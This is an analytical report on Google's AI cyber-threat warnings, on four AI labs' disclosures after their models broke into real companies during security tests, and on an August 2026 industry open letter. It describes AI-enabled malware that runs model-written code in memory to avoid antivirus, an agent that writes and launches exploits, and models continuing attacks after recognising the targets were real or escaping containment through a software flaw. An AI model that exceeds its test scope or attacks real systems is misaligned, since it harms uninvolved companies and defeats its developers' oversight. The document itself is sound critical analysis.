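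On 17 December 2025, Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, told two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security in written testimony that attackers were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). Some of this malware uses a language model to generate new code while it runs. He called the development "still nascent." His source was a November report in which Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), the company's team for tracking hackers, said without qualification that attackers "are deploying" such malware. Sandra Joyce, the vice president in charge of threat intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that they were "experimenting with deploying" it. Both executives, writing under their own names, stated the finding more cautiously than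 the report did.

Hansen also believed AI could reverse the imbalance in which attackers need to succeed only once but defenders can't make a mistake. He expected CodeMender, a Google agent that repairs flaws in code, to be the most significant security advance in many years.

The next report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 12 February, was cautious. The team had not seen government hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities." One of its main examples was HONESTCUE, a program that requests source code from Google's Gemini model, compiles it in memory and uses it to download more malware. The downloaded malware doesn't have to be saved to disk, where antivirus software would look for it. Google thought one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing HONESTCUE.

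Joyce gave an interview two months later for Mitchell (2026), *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. She said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen, but added, "I think we're going to see it very, very soon."

By 11 May, Google's tone had changed. The new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It also reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google said its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" that. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, was blunter, telling O'Brien (2026) "It's here" in *'It's here': Google issues dire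 warning after catching hackers using AI*.

The September report described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a group of AI agents there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* explains that the attacker built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own technical problems and switched internet addresses without help. In under six hours they stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. However, Google said it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A person had still broken in first and chosen what the agents should do.

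### What happened next

Ten weeks later Google reported something very close to one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. When a developer releases a security update, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, but exploit_agent needs no person between the update and the attack, so customers have less time to install the update. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests the operator had moved beyond testing, though a comment in one file called the system a "pilot."

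| Statement | How sure Google sounded | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adkins: someone will assemble a complete AI attack kit | Sure that it would come, vague about when | Attackers had been using such kits since at least August, mostly against simple flaws |
| Hansen: attackers are trying out AI-enabled malware | Stated as fact, but "nascent" | Google described more of it in February and May |
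| February report: no breakthrough, but more agentic tools will come | Fairly sure | The tools came within months |
| Joyce: fully agentic mass attacks are coming "very, very soon" | "I think" | One automated operation, with no sign of mass scale |
| May report: AI helped criminals find and exploit a new flaw | "High confidence" | Hard to check, because Google withheld the names |
| September report: no fully autonomous attacks yet | Firm | Google found exploit_agent |

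Adkins's forecast is the hardest to score because its timing is vague. ThreatCluster's article puts the complete kit "a few years" away, then quotes her as expecting "a slow ramp over the six to 18 months." She may have meant that the kit would take years to arrive and then some months to spread, in which case her forecast was too slow. If she meant six to 18 months from the interview, she was about right.

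Chuvakin's warning was more accurate. ARTEX, the best-known of the new kits, is an open-source framework for security testing that attackers used against real victims, much as he had feared. It coordinates AI agents through the stages of an intrusion, from scanning a target to completing the attacker's objectives. But Google says these frameworks exploit "low-complexity" flaws, so they are far from being able to hack any company on request.

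The September report may have been out of date when Google published it. SiliconANGLE says the report covered the second quarter of 2026, and the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Readers who took "not yet observed" to describe September could have been reassured by evidence that ended in June.

Hansen's hopes for defenders look less well supported. Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. There were 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise in disclosures could partly be good news, since defenders also use AI to find and report flaws, but the rise in zero-day exploits is harder to explain that way.

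Other organisations have reported the same general trend. The FBI's alert covered attacks on finance, government, healthcare and energy, among other sectors. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. This is only partial corroboration, because they work for Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products and so has a similar interest.

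Google has since made a forecast that outsiders can test more easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of mid-November, or by about May 2027. The headline uses the shorter figure. The forecast would be easier still to test if Google had said what counts as sophisticated.

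### How Google makes a threat report

Google draws on three main sources for its warnings. It can read what suspected attackers type into Gemini. Mandiant, the incident-response company it owns, investigates break-ins for clients. Its researchers also look for malware samples and badly secured servers on the open internet.

Google can't see what attackers ask other companies' models, and only the attacker sees what goes into a model running on the attacker's own computer. Google says it traced some government hackers through their failures of "operational security," so its cases probably over-represent careless people. Its finding that government hackers use Gemini mainly for coding and research therefore describes only those it caught. The September threat report from Anthropic (2026), which describes attempts to misuse its Claude models, has the same limitation.

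Outsiders have to take much of Google's account of the May zero-day on trust, because Google didn't name the software, the criminals or the AI model, though it said the model was probably neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos. Google did explain its "high confidence" that AI was involved: the exploit contained many tutorial-style comments, a tidy textbook layout and a made-up severity score. Those are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code.

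Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw depends on the type of flaw. The software's developer had written an exception that contradicted its two-factor login check. Ordinary scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe inputs, so they tend to miss mistakes in logic, while language models are good at noticing when two parts of the code contradict each other. That's plausible, but people find such mistakes too. The attacker also still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw was less useful than "bypassed two-factor authentication" might suggest.

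Google has reasons for withholding names. Customers may not have installed the fix, victims expect confidentiality, and attackers would like to know how Google spotted them. As a result, outsiders can rarely verify a case built on Gemini's logs or Mandiant's client work. Malware is easier to check because other researchers can examine the same program. ESET, another security company, first found PROMPTSPY, an Android program that asks Gemini which buttons to press on a victim's phone, and Google then added its own analysis. For the February report, Google gave registered users a free list of technical traces to search for on their own networks.

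### Was the February report publicity?

In SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Google's warning "poorly orchestrated PR of Google's AI technology" at a time when investors were losing interest in generative AI. He objected to "sensationalized conclusions" about the "alleged omnipotence" of AI in hacking. Government hackers might use AI to speed up simple tasks, he said, but that didn't mean AI could write sophisticated malware or carry out a whole attack.

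The report doesn't contain those conclusions. It says the team had seen no breakthrough by government hackers and had found no evidence of attackers using autonomous agents in real operations. It also says criminals hadn't made breakthroughs in AI tools. Kolochenko and Google largely agreed on what AI could do in February. Google also disclosed that North Korean and Iranian hackers use its product, which would be an unusual way to advertise it.

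His case about emphasis is stronger. The report refers to Gemini's "exceptional reasoning capability" and includes an invitation to "Get a Demo" near the top. Its first subject is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign. Google concedes that distillation doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk. It mainly harms the developer whose work is copied, in this case Google.

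The objection applies better to the May report than to the one he was criticising. The May report's opening describes "industrial-scale" use, but its body says that attackers, like everybody else, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting.

Kolochenko also warned that Google might be liable for attacks by people it knew were misusing Gemini, and claimed that cheap guardrails and better checks on customers "could have prevented the reported abuse." The legal risk may be real, but the claim about prevention is too strong. HONESTCUE sends prompts for short programs that download and run a file, which many honest developers also need. Checks on new customers would stop some attackers, but others steal existing accounts. Mandiant handled cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 of AI charges on a victim's account in a day.

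He isn't a neutral critic either. ImmuniWeb reposted his comments from Riley's SiliconANGLE article with a "Talk to an Expert" link underneath.

### What Google sells alongside the warnings

In May, Google presented its findings in a company blog post called *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a title that openly connects the threats to Google's defenses. In November it introduced Google AI Threat Defense together with the report on exploit_agent. The product combines Gemini, CodeMender, Mandiant's intelligence and technology from Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google recently bought. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* quotes Hultquist as saying "we will have to embrace agentic defense. Or we risk falling behind." He may be right, since people can't review attacks fast enough when they take only minutes. Installing updates quickly would also help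 against exploit_agent, and Google recommends that too.

One of the two products Joyce promoted in her April interview was a Gemini tool that interprets conversations on underground sites. She told Mitchell that it was 98% accurate, whereas the older search method had a false positive rate of 90%. These figures measure different things. If a forum has 100,000 posts and 100 of them are relevant to a customer, a tool that judges 98% of both relevant and irrelevant posts correctly will catch 98 of the 100. It will also flag 1,998 irrelevant posts, so about 95% of its alerts will be false. If "false positive rate" means the share of alerts that are wrong, both of Joyce's figures could describe the same tool. A buyer should ask for the same measure for both methods.

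### Losing control of AI

On 27 February 2026, Google Cloud's security office published advice that covered the risk of losing control of AI. Hansen (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, recommends addressing it with "overarching governance" of product launches, software development and business processes. He worries that a company might lose track of how it uses AI at some step in its work, and calls this a governance problem.

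Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same name for a different risk, that of a model that can evade human oversight. Suppose a bank's loans department lets a chatbot approve applications and nobody in charge knows. A launch review of the kind Hansen recommends would probably catch this, but it might pass a model that behaves well during the review and badly afterwards. Customers who read only the newsletter would learn how to prevent unapproved uses of AI, but hardly anything about models that evade oversight.

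According to the newsletter, Google's own security operations are "semi-autonomous," with people still involved, and the eventual aim is an "autonomous, self-defending state." Agents already sort alerts and hunt for threats without help. Those jobs are fairly low-risk if the agents can't change anything. Shutting down a customer's servers would be riskier, and Adkins said on the podcast that such decisions might need human approval.

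Hansen also told Congress how Google protects its models. It trains Gemini on realistic attacks so that the model learns to ignore malicious instructions, and an internal team continuously runs automated prompt injections against it. Other checks examine the model's inputs and outputs. Google applies zero trust to its staff and devices, an approach it developed after Chinese hackers attacked the company more than 15 years ago. These measures are sensible, and outsiders can test some of them by attacking the public version of Gemini. But Hansen gave no figures for how often Google's own attacks succeed.

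Hansen was also more optimistic about prompt injection than some experts. Both his testimony and the newsletter compare it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and suggest similar defences. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against that comparison, and the same newsletter promotes a podcast whose guest says skilled attackers beat every known defence. But Hansen did tell Congress that protecting models takes several layers of defence and is never finished.

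Google often discusses its own models in these warnings, but nearly always as something an attacker might misuse or break. The May report divides its findings into "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target," with no heading for a model that does harm by itself. Even "Rogue Actions," a category from Google's security framework, refers there to the *exploitation* of an AI system with too much access. Hansen's testimony covers autonomous agents only in one sentence on their "rapidly emerging risks" and a mention of new guidance.

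Division of labour partly explains the omission. Threat-intelligence analysts study attackers, and Google DeepMind writes about dangerous models in the Frontier Safety Framework. That is a reasonable excuse for Joyce and Hultquist, but a weaker one for Hansen, who has "safety" in his job title and was telling Congress how Google secures its own AI. The omission also matters in practice because Gemini breached three companies in a failed security test.

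### The four questions for Google

1. Whose risk do the statements describe? Mainly the threat from attackers, to Google's customers and to everyone else. Google's own models appear mostly as tools or targets, and seldom as a source of harm in their own right.

2. What does Google gain if people believe them? Demand for its threat intelligence, Mandiant, Wiz and AI Threat Defense, and a reason for lawmakers to see AI as necessary for defence. It also takes a risk, because each report puts in writing that Google knew about misuse of Gemini.

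3. What can an outsider check? The forecasts, against later events and other organisations' reports. Researchers can examine malware samples and test the public Gemini. They can't see Gemini's logs, Mandiant's client files or the results of Google's internal attacks.

4. Does the evidence show a match, a partial match, a gap, or nothing checkable? The warnings about attackers broadly match what followed, and the written reports were more careful than their critics allowed. On Google's own practice the answer is a partial match. It publishes cases of Gemini's misuse and says it closes the accounts involved, but how well its internal controls work is mostly uncheckable.

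## Four companies' accounts of failed security tests

By July 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had broken into real companies' computer systems during tests that should have been closed off from the internet. All four developers were working with Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up that tests models before release. Companies rarely have to explain such similar accidents at about the same time, so readers can compare what each company told the public, how quickly, and through whom.

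### What went wrong

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a piece of secret information in a simulated network and tell a model to break in and retrieve it, which shows the developer how much the model could help a real attacker. Developers often run these tests without the public version's filters to measure the model itself. They then rely on the test environment to contain the model.

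Irregular's test machines had live internet access, although the instructions given to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models stated that there was none. Irregular had also invented a company for the models to attack, and its engineers didn't know that the company's name matched a real web domain. Some models searched for the invented company, found the real one and treated it as part of the exercise, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that checking every internet connection beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

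The failures were rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports them in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But developers run many of these tests. At Anthropic's rate, another 10,000 runs would have about a one in three chance of at least one more break-in, assuming the runs are independent.

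The companies described the fault differently. Meta called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular." OpenAI cited a misconfigured testing environment but didn't say who had misconfigured it. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, listed checks both firms had failed to make, and promised to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular stressed this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action." That seems to be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because it means the models needed little skill to break into real companies.

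Irregular also hasn't explained clearly how the connection came to be open. It wrote that it had made internet access available unintentionally, and in the same post, as CyberScoop also reported, it defended controlled access as sometimes critical for a realistic test. Both statements could be true of different tests, but a customer can't tell from them whether someone misconfigured the access or the two firms had never agreed on whether to allow it.

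### Counting the victims

Anthropic and Google each reported three break-ins, and OpenAI and Meta reported one each. These eight break-ins probably had fewer than eight victims, since Irregular writes that several different models mistook the same real domain for their simulated target. Models from all four developers may have broken into the little-known company that owns that domain within a few months. If they did, and the remaining break-ins each had a different victim, there were five victims in total.

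Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and are "not materially separate incidents." An expert quoted by The Record accused the firm of wordplay, objecting that incidents with a shared root cause are not necessarily a single incident. The expert is right, because Irregular traces the issue to one test scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. For a company deciding whether to trust Irregular's fix, a faulty connection shared by several scenarios is a much bigger problem than one faulty scenario.

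### Which OpenAI incidents came from Irregular

Press reports have mixed these up. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of a Guardian story, includes the Hugging Face break-in among the attacks that involved Irregular. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) kept it separate from two newer cases:

- **Irregular's tests.** A model attacked a real website whose name matched the invented target's. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data.
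- **The UK AI Security Institute (AISI).** This government body had switched on internet access deliberately, so that agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.
- **Hugging Face.** This happened in OpenAI's own internal test, without Irregular.

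The Hugging Face case was also a different kind of failure. The models in the tests by Irregular's customers used access that had been left open. ComplexDiscovery explains that OpenAI's test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and that they got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's case is more worrying because more careful setup alone wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

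The public also learned of this attack differently, from its victim. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack, and the company announced it on 16 July. Five days later, according to Lawfare, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, dates OpenAI's own discovery to 20 July, one day before that disclosure. OpenAI deserves only modest credit for its speed, since Hugging Face had already gone public and other people were looking for the culprit.

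OpenAI deserves more credit for its later disclosures. By the end of July it had acknowledged that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). Two of its staff gave further details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. METR investigated independently and published its findings in late August, including that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. None of the four companies seems to have published anything comparable about Irregular's tests, though Anthropic's post comes closest.

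OpenAI hasn't always disclosed incidents quickly, however. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* mentions that OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, a packaging service for the Ruby programming language, in May. OpenAI revealed this only much later, and Engadget doesn't say when the company found out.

### When each company knew, and when it spoke

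The table covers only the incidents in Irregular's tests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of events | From April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | May 2026 |
| When the company learned | 23–24 July, from its own review | 29 July, from Irregular | Late July, from Irregular | Late July, from Irregular |
| Date of publication | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |
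| Disclosure lag | 6–7 days | 6 days | About a week | About seven weeks |
| Who published first | The company | The company | The Information | The Wall Street Journal |
| Who spoke | Unsigned company post | Unsigned company post | Andy Stone, spokesperson | Heather Adkins, security vice president, and a spokesperson |
| What the company explained | Cause, models involved, how each behaved, errors on both sides | Cause, type of target, known effects | Cause and model involved | Cause, outline of three cases, that the model stopped |
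| What it left out | Victims' names, most transcripts | Model's name, victim, dates | Victim, dates, extent of harm, whether the model stopped | Model's name, victims, when they heard |

Irregular confirmed on 18 September that it had told the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic, however, found the break-ins itself when OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to search its own records, and it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The four companies then made their disclosures separately, with Google last, as Constantin (2026) describes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

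凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, says Irregular told Google in May, which would make the lag about four months. This is probably a mistake. The tests took place in May, but Irregular has said on the record that it told Google in late July, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the end of July. Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's own review.

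The disclosure lag doesn't include the time before anybody noticed an incident. Anthropic's earliest incidents became public three to four months after they happened, and Google's after about four months, so the two companies are much closer when the delay is measured from the incident itself. AISI spotted its own problem three days after its test began, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Slow detection may have mattered more to the victims than slow publication, because they needed to know that somebody had been inside their systems. The first two companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

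### Meta's statement

Meta's account came from a spokesperson, Andy Stone, after The Information reported the breach earlier the same day. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes him as blaming Irregular's misconfiguration and adding that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies."

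Stone's comparison fits either of two models that Anthropic had described six days earlier. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while the other recognised that its target was real and carried on. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* relays The Information's claim that Muse Spark 1.1 altered the other company's internal environment. Stone's published remarks neither confirm nor deny this claim.

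Stone promised "a full retrospective" once Meta had the facts. As of November, Meta doesn't seem to have published one. Stone set no date, so Meta hasn't strictly broken its word, but this is the easiest promise in the episode for an outsider to check, and the longer the delay, the worse it looks.

### What Adkins's statement establishes

Adkins is the only security executive named in the four accounts. She said that Gemini had treated the websites as part of the test. She then made three other claims that sound stronger than they are.

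Adkins says that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped." Engadget reports Google's explanation that Gemini stopped after realising that it had broken into real services, and a commentary in SC Media says it stopped "once it got in." In both accounts Gemini was already inside, so Adkins's claim establishes at most that the model went no further. How far it had already gone also matters. Anthropic's research model stopped by itself too, but by then it had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broken into one company, which Anthropic admitted was further than it wanted. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered. If so, it probably stopped fairly early, but Google has published no transcript that would let anyone confirm this.

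Three stops in three cases is also a small sample. A model that stops only half the time would stop in all three one time in eight.

**"We ensured the three entities were made aware."** Adkins didn't say who told the companies, or when. It may have been Irregular, which says it also made sure the affected parties were told. A Google spokesperson added that the company had notified authorities, but didn't say which ones. Outsiders can't check Adkins's claim. A victim that nobody told could normally contradict it in public, but Google hasn't named the three companies, so that victim wouldn't know it was one of them. The claim is probably still true, because Google would run a serious risk by inventing it.

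Google's Adkins says the breaches "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly." That is true if Gemini stopped because of its training. The breaches highlight at least as clearly the importance of checking whether a test machine is connected to the internet, since by Google's own account the outside control failed and only the model's behaviour remained as a safeguard. Adkins chose the lesson in which Google's own work succeeded. Microsoft's and Amazon's executives, who favour controls outside the model, would presumably have chosen the other.

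Google also told reporters that it didn't count the events as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, because Gemini had stopped. Anthropic similarly described its own cases as "closer to" an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it conceded that the line isn't perfectly sharp. Google's use of the word is defensible, but a model can cause a safety incident without being misaligned.

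Google also compared Gemini to an ethical hacker who helps companies find their weaknesses, ifeng (凤凰网) reports. Ethical hackers in a bug bounty programme have the company's permission and report what they find. These three companies hadn't given anyone permission, and Google didn't know about the break-ins for about two months.

The weakest argument appears in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which reports Google's view that no announcement was needed because its safety checks had worked as intended. Nobody intended the model to be on the internet. The same article contrasts Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, which it says did not stop. That is only partly right:

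- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. Software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
- The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

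Anthropic's flattering claim that its newest model behaved best is easier to believe because the company also published results that embarrassed it. Anthropic also warned that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison, whereas Adkins offered only the flattering part.

### Seven weeks

Google's silence can reasonably be defended. Companies that discover a breach normally tell the victims and the authorities first, because early publicity can draw other attackers to a system that still has the same weakness. Quick accounts are also often incomplete. OpenAI had to widen its description of the Hugging Face breach within ten days, and ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident. The general warning was already public, and Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. If so, Google's silence didn't leave anybody exposed to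 that fault.

Anthropic's timetable casts doubt on much of this. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published three days later, while still trying to reach one of them. It protected all three by leaving out their names. Google could have done the same by mid-August.

For seven weeks, others lacked an accurate picture of how widespread the problem was. Three developers had come forward within a week, so observers had reason to think, wrongly, that Google had nothing to report. Irregular added to that impression. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, reported on 7 August that the firm wouldn't say whether other developers were affected. Then, before Google had said anything, Irregular wrote in a post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers." Further down, the post mentions only "some of the relevant parties." A testing firm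 has good reason to keep its customers' secrets, but Irregular could have done so without implying that every affected developer had come forward.

That August, other developers and testing firms were deciding how urgently to search their own records. They might have searched harder if they had known that the tally was four developers out of four rather than three. Meanwhile, Google published its September threat report, which, according to SiliconANGLE, described how a group allegedly linked to China had tried to use Gemini to design an automated hacking framework.

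Google didn't claim to be following normal practice, so the question of what is normal matters less. According to The Irish Times, Google felt that the hacks "did not require public disclosure." Engadget gives the lack of harm to the companies as the reason. So Google had already decided that no announcement was necessary when the Journal called. It had taken the newspaper seven weeks to find out about the hacks. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) and the other reports all credit the Journal with the story.

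The disagreement is over what makes an incident worth publishing. Google's decision is defensible if the standard is harm and Google is right about the harm, but not if the standard is what other people could learn. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding doesn't have to cause harm or reveal a wider pattern to be worth sharing, according to 凤凰网. The second standard is better for a technology whose developers are still finding out how it behaves. Following it would also have helped Google. Anthropic had just written that it needed more testing to know whether advanced models are more likely to stop when a target turns out to be real, and Google apparently had three unpublished cases in which one did.

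Google's security executives publish a great deal about how other people misuse Gemini, but the company kept quiet about what Gemini did by itself until a reporter asked. This does not show that Google broke a public promise, and whether any law required it to report is a separate question.

### What the companies changed

Irregular shut down the affected test, reviewed its logs and promised several layers of monitoring. It is having people check more model actions by hand and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck invented company names before every run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test is built. These measures address what went wrong, but they may be hard to keep up. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything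 a model does in a hacking test as suspicious.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. In its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the training pause too broadly, as a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic also promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, tougher checks on vendors, and a review by METR with access to every transcript. The pauses are better evidence of concern than the promises, because pausing sets a developer back against its rivals.

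OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, who monitors the models and who must be told about an incident. It also planned to bring together government institutes, testing firms and other developers to develop shared practices. Its list covers the right subjects, but OpenAI did not commit to a specific rule on any of them. Meta promised an investigation and a retrospective.

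Adkins said Google worked with Irregular to change its testing process. Neither Engadget nor TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports what the changes were. Anthropic was more open about both its models and its tests. It wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and that it would give its models more training on this point. Adkins presented training as the lesson of the Gemini break-ins, but the only change Google has mentioned is to its tests.

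## The August 2026 open letter on AI-enabled attacks

On 27 August 2026, in the middle of its seven-week silence about Gemini's break-ins, Google signed a public warning about AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI led the effort, and Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic also signed. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories say they expect such attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, leaving a "limited window" to strengthen defences. They ask nearly everyone to act but make no commitments of their own.

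### Who signed

The letter's signatories are organisations, which apply at OpenAI's invitation and are listed by name once OpenAI approves them. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* attributed the letter to the companies' "leaders", and somebody senior at each company presumably agreed to it, but the letter's page lists only "supporting organizations." The letter therefore doesn't commit any chief executive or CISO personally, so none would be breaking a personal promise if Microsoft, for example, ignored every recommendation.

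Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) counted more than 100 signatories on the first day. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130, and TechInformed later reported more than 150. The signatories include cloud providers, security vendors, banks, card networks and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into the month before. Meta isn't in the long but partial list in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), but it may still have signed.

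### What they ask for, and who would pay

The signatories divide their requests among four groups. They say little about who should pay and don't specify how to judge success, so the last two columns of the table below are inferences.

| Who should act | Request | Who pays | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders | The organisation | No |
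| Every organisation | Fix the worst weaknesses and verify the fixes | The organisation | Only an auditor, or an attacker |
| Every organisation | Upgrade or replace weak systems, and protect those it can't patch in other ways | The organisation, perhaps heavily | Rarely |
| Every organisation | Demand better security in what it buys, builds and deploys, including AI-written code | The organisation and its suppliers | Partly, from contracts |
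| Every organisation | Use cheaper AI models widely and frontier models on the hardest problems | The organisation, to AI companies | No |
| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously against frontier models | The companies | Only if they publish results |
| Security and technology companies | Make AI-powered defence usable for critical infrastructure, with hands-on help | The companies or their customers | Partly, from prices and customer numbers |
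| Security and technology companies | Share threat intelligence and tested procedures | The companies | Partly |
| Governments | Fund defence, starting with essential services | Taxpayers | Yes, from budgets |
| Governments | Coordinate responses and share intelligence | Taxpayers | Partly |
| Governments | Speed up trusted-access programmes and get defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local governments | Taxpayers, or AI companies that give discounts | Yes, from enrolment figures |
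| Governments | Impose costs on attackers | Taxpayers | Yes, from sanctions and prosecutions |
| AI developers | Provide model access, "significant funding", training and support | AI developers | Partly, since "significant" has no figure |
| AI developers | Make agents' identities traceable and share monitoring methods | AI developers | Shared methods, yes; internal tracing, no |
| AI developers | Invest in authorised testing, private reporting of flaws and verified fixes | AI developers | Partly, from public security notices |

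The signatories suggest some good measures of progress, such as how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. But they give no starting figures, targets or dates, and they don't say who should collect the numbers. Axios found no commitments, deadlines or specific investments by the signatories, so SecurityWeek's word "pledge" is too strong.

The letter's most expensive requests apply to organisations that may be least able to afford them. John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, which secures industrial and connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that fixing flaws in critical infrastructure is "glacial." A plant has to negotiate a time to shut down its equipment, which may not restart. The signatories recognise this and ask for other protections where a system can't be patched, but someone still has to design and check them.

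The letter's list of requests for AI developers is the shortest, at about 65 words, compared with about 100 for organisations in general. Yet on the day the letter was published, SiliconANGLE described the developers' list as the longest, and Axios reported that it included a request to give defenders access to developers' most capable models during major incidents. The text on OpenAI's site contains no such request. OpenAI may have revised the letter, or the reporters may have seen a different draft.

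### Is the warning sound?

AI developers see what their models can do before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. Anthropic gave much the same warning in April, when it announced its early-access programme and before anyone had disclosed the break-ins described above, so OpenAI didn't invent the danger in August to explain away its own trouble.

In June, the heads of six government cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, backed the warning by signing *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They advised organisations to take unnecessary systems offline, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for breaches. They also recommended using AI for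 defence but cautioned, as a security vendor probably would not, that success "will not come from having the most tools".

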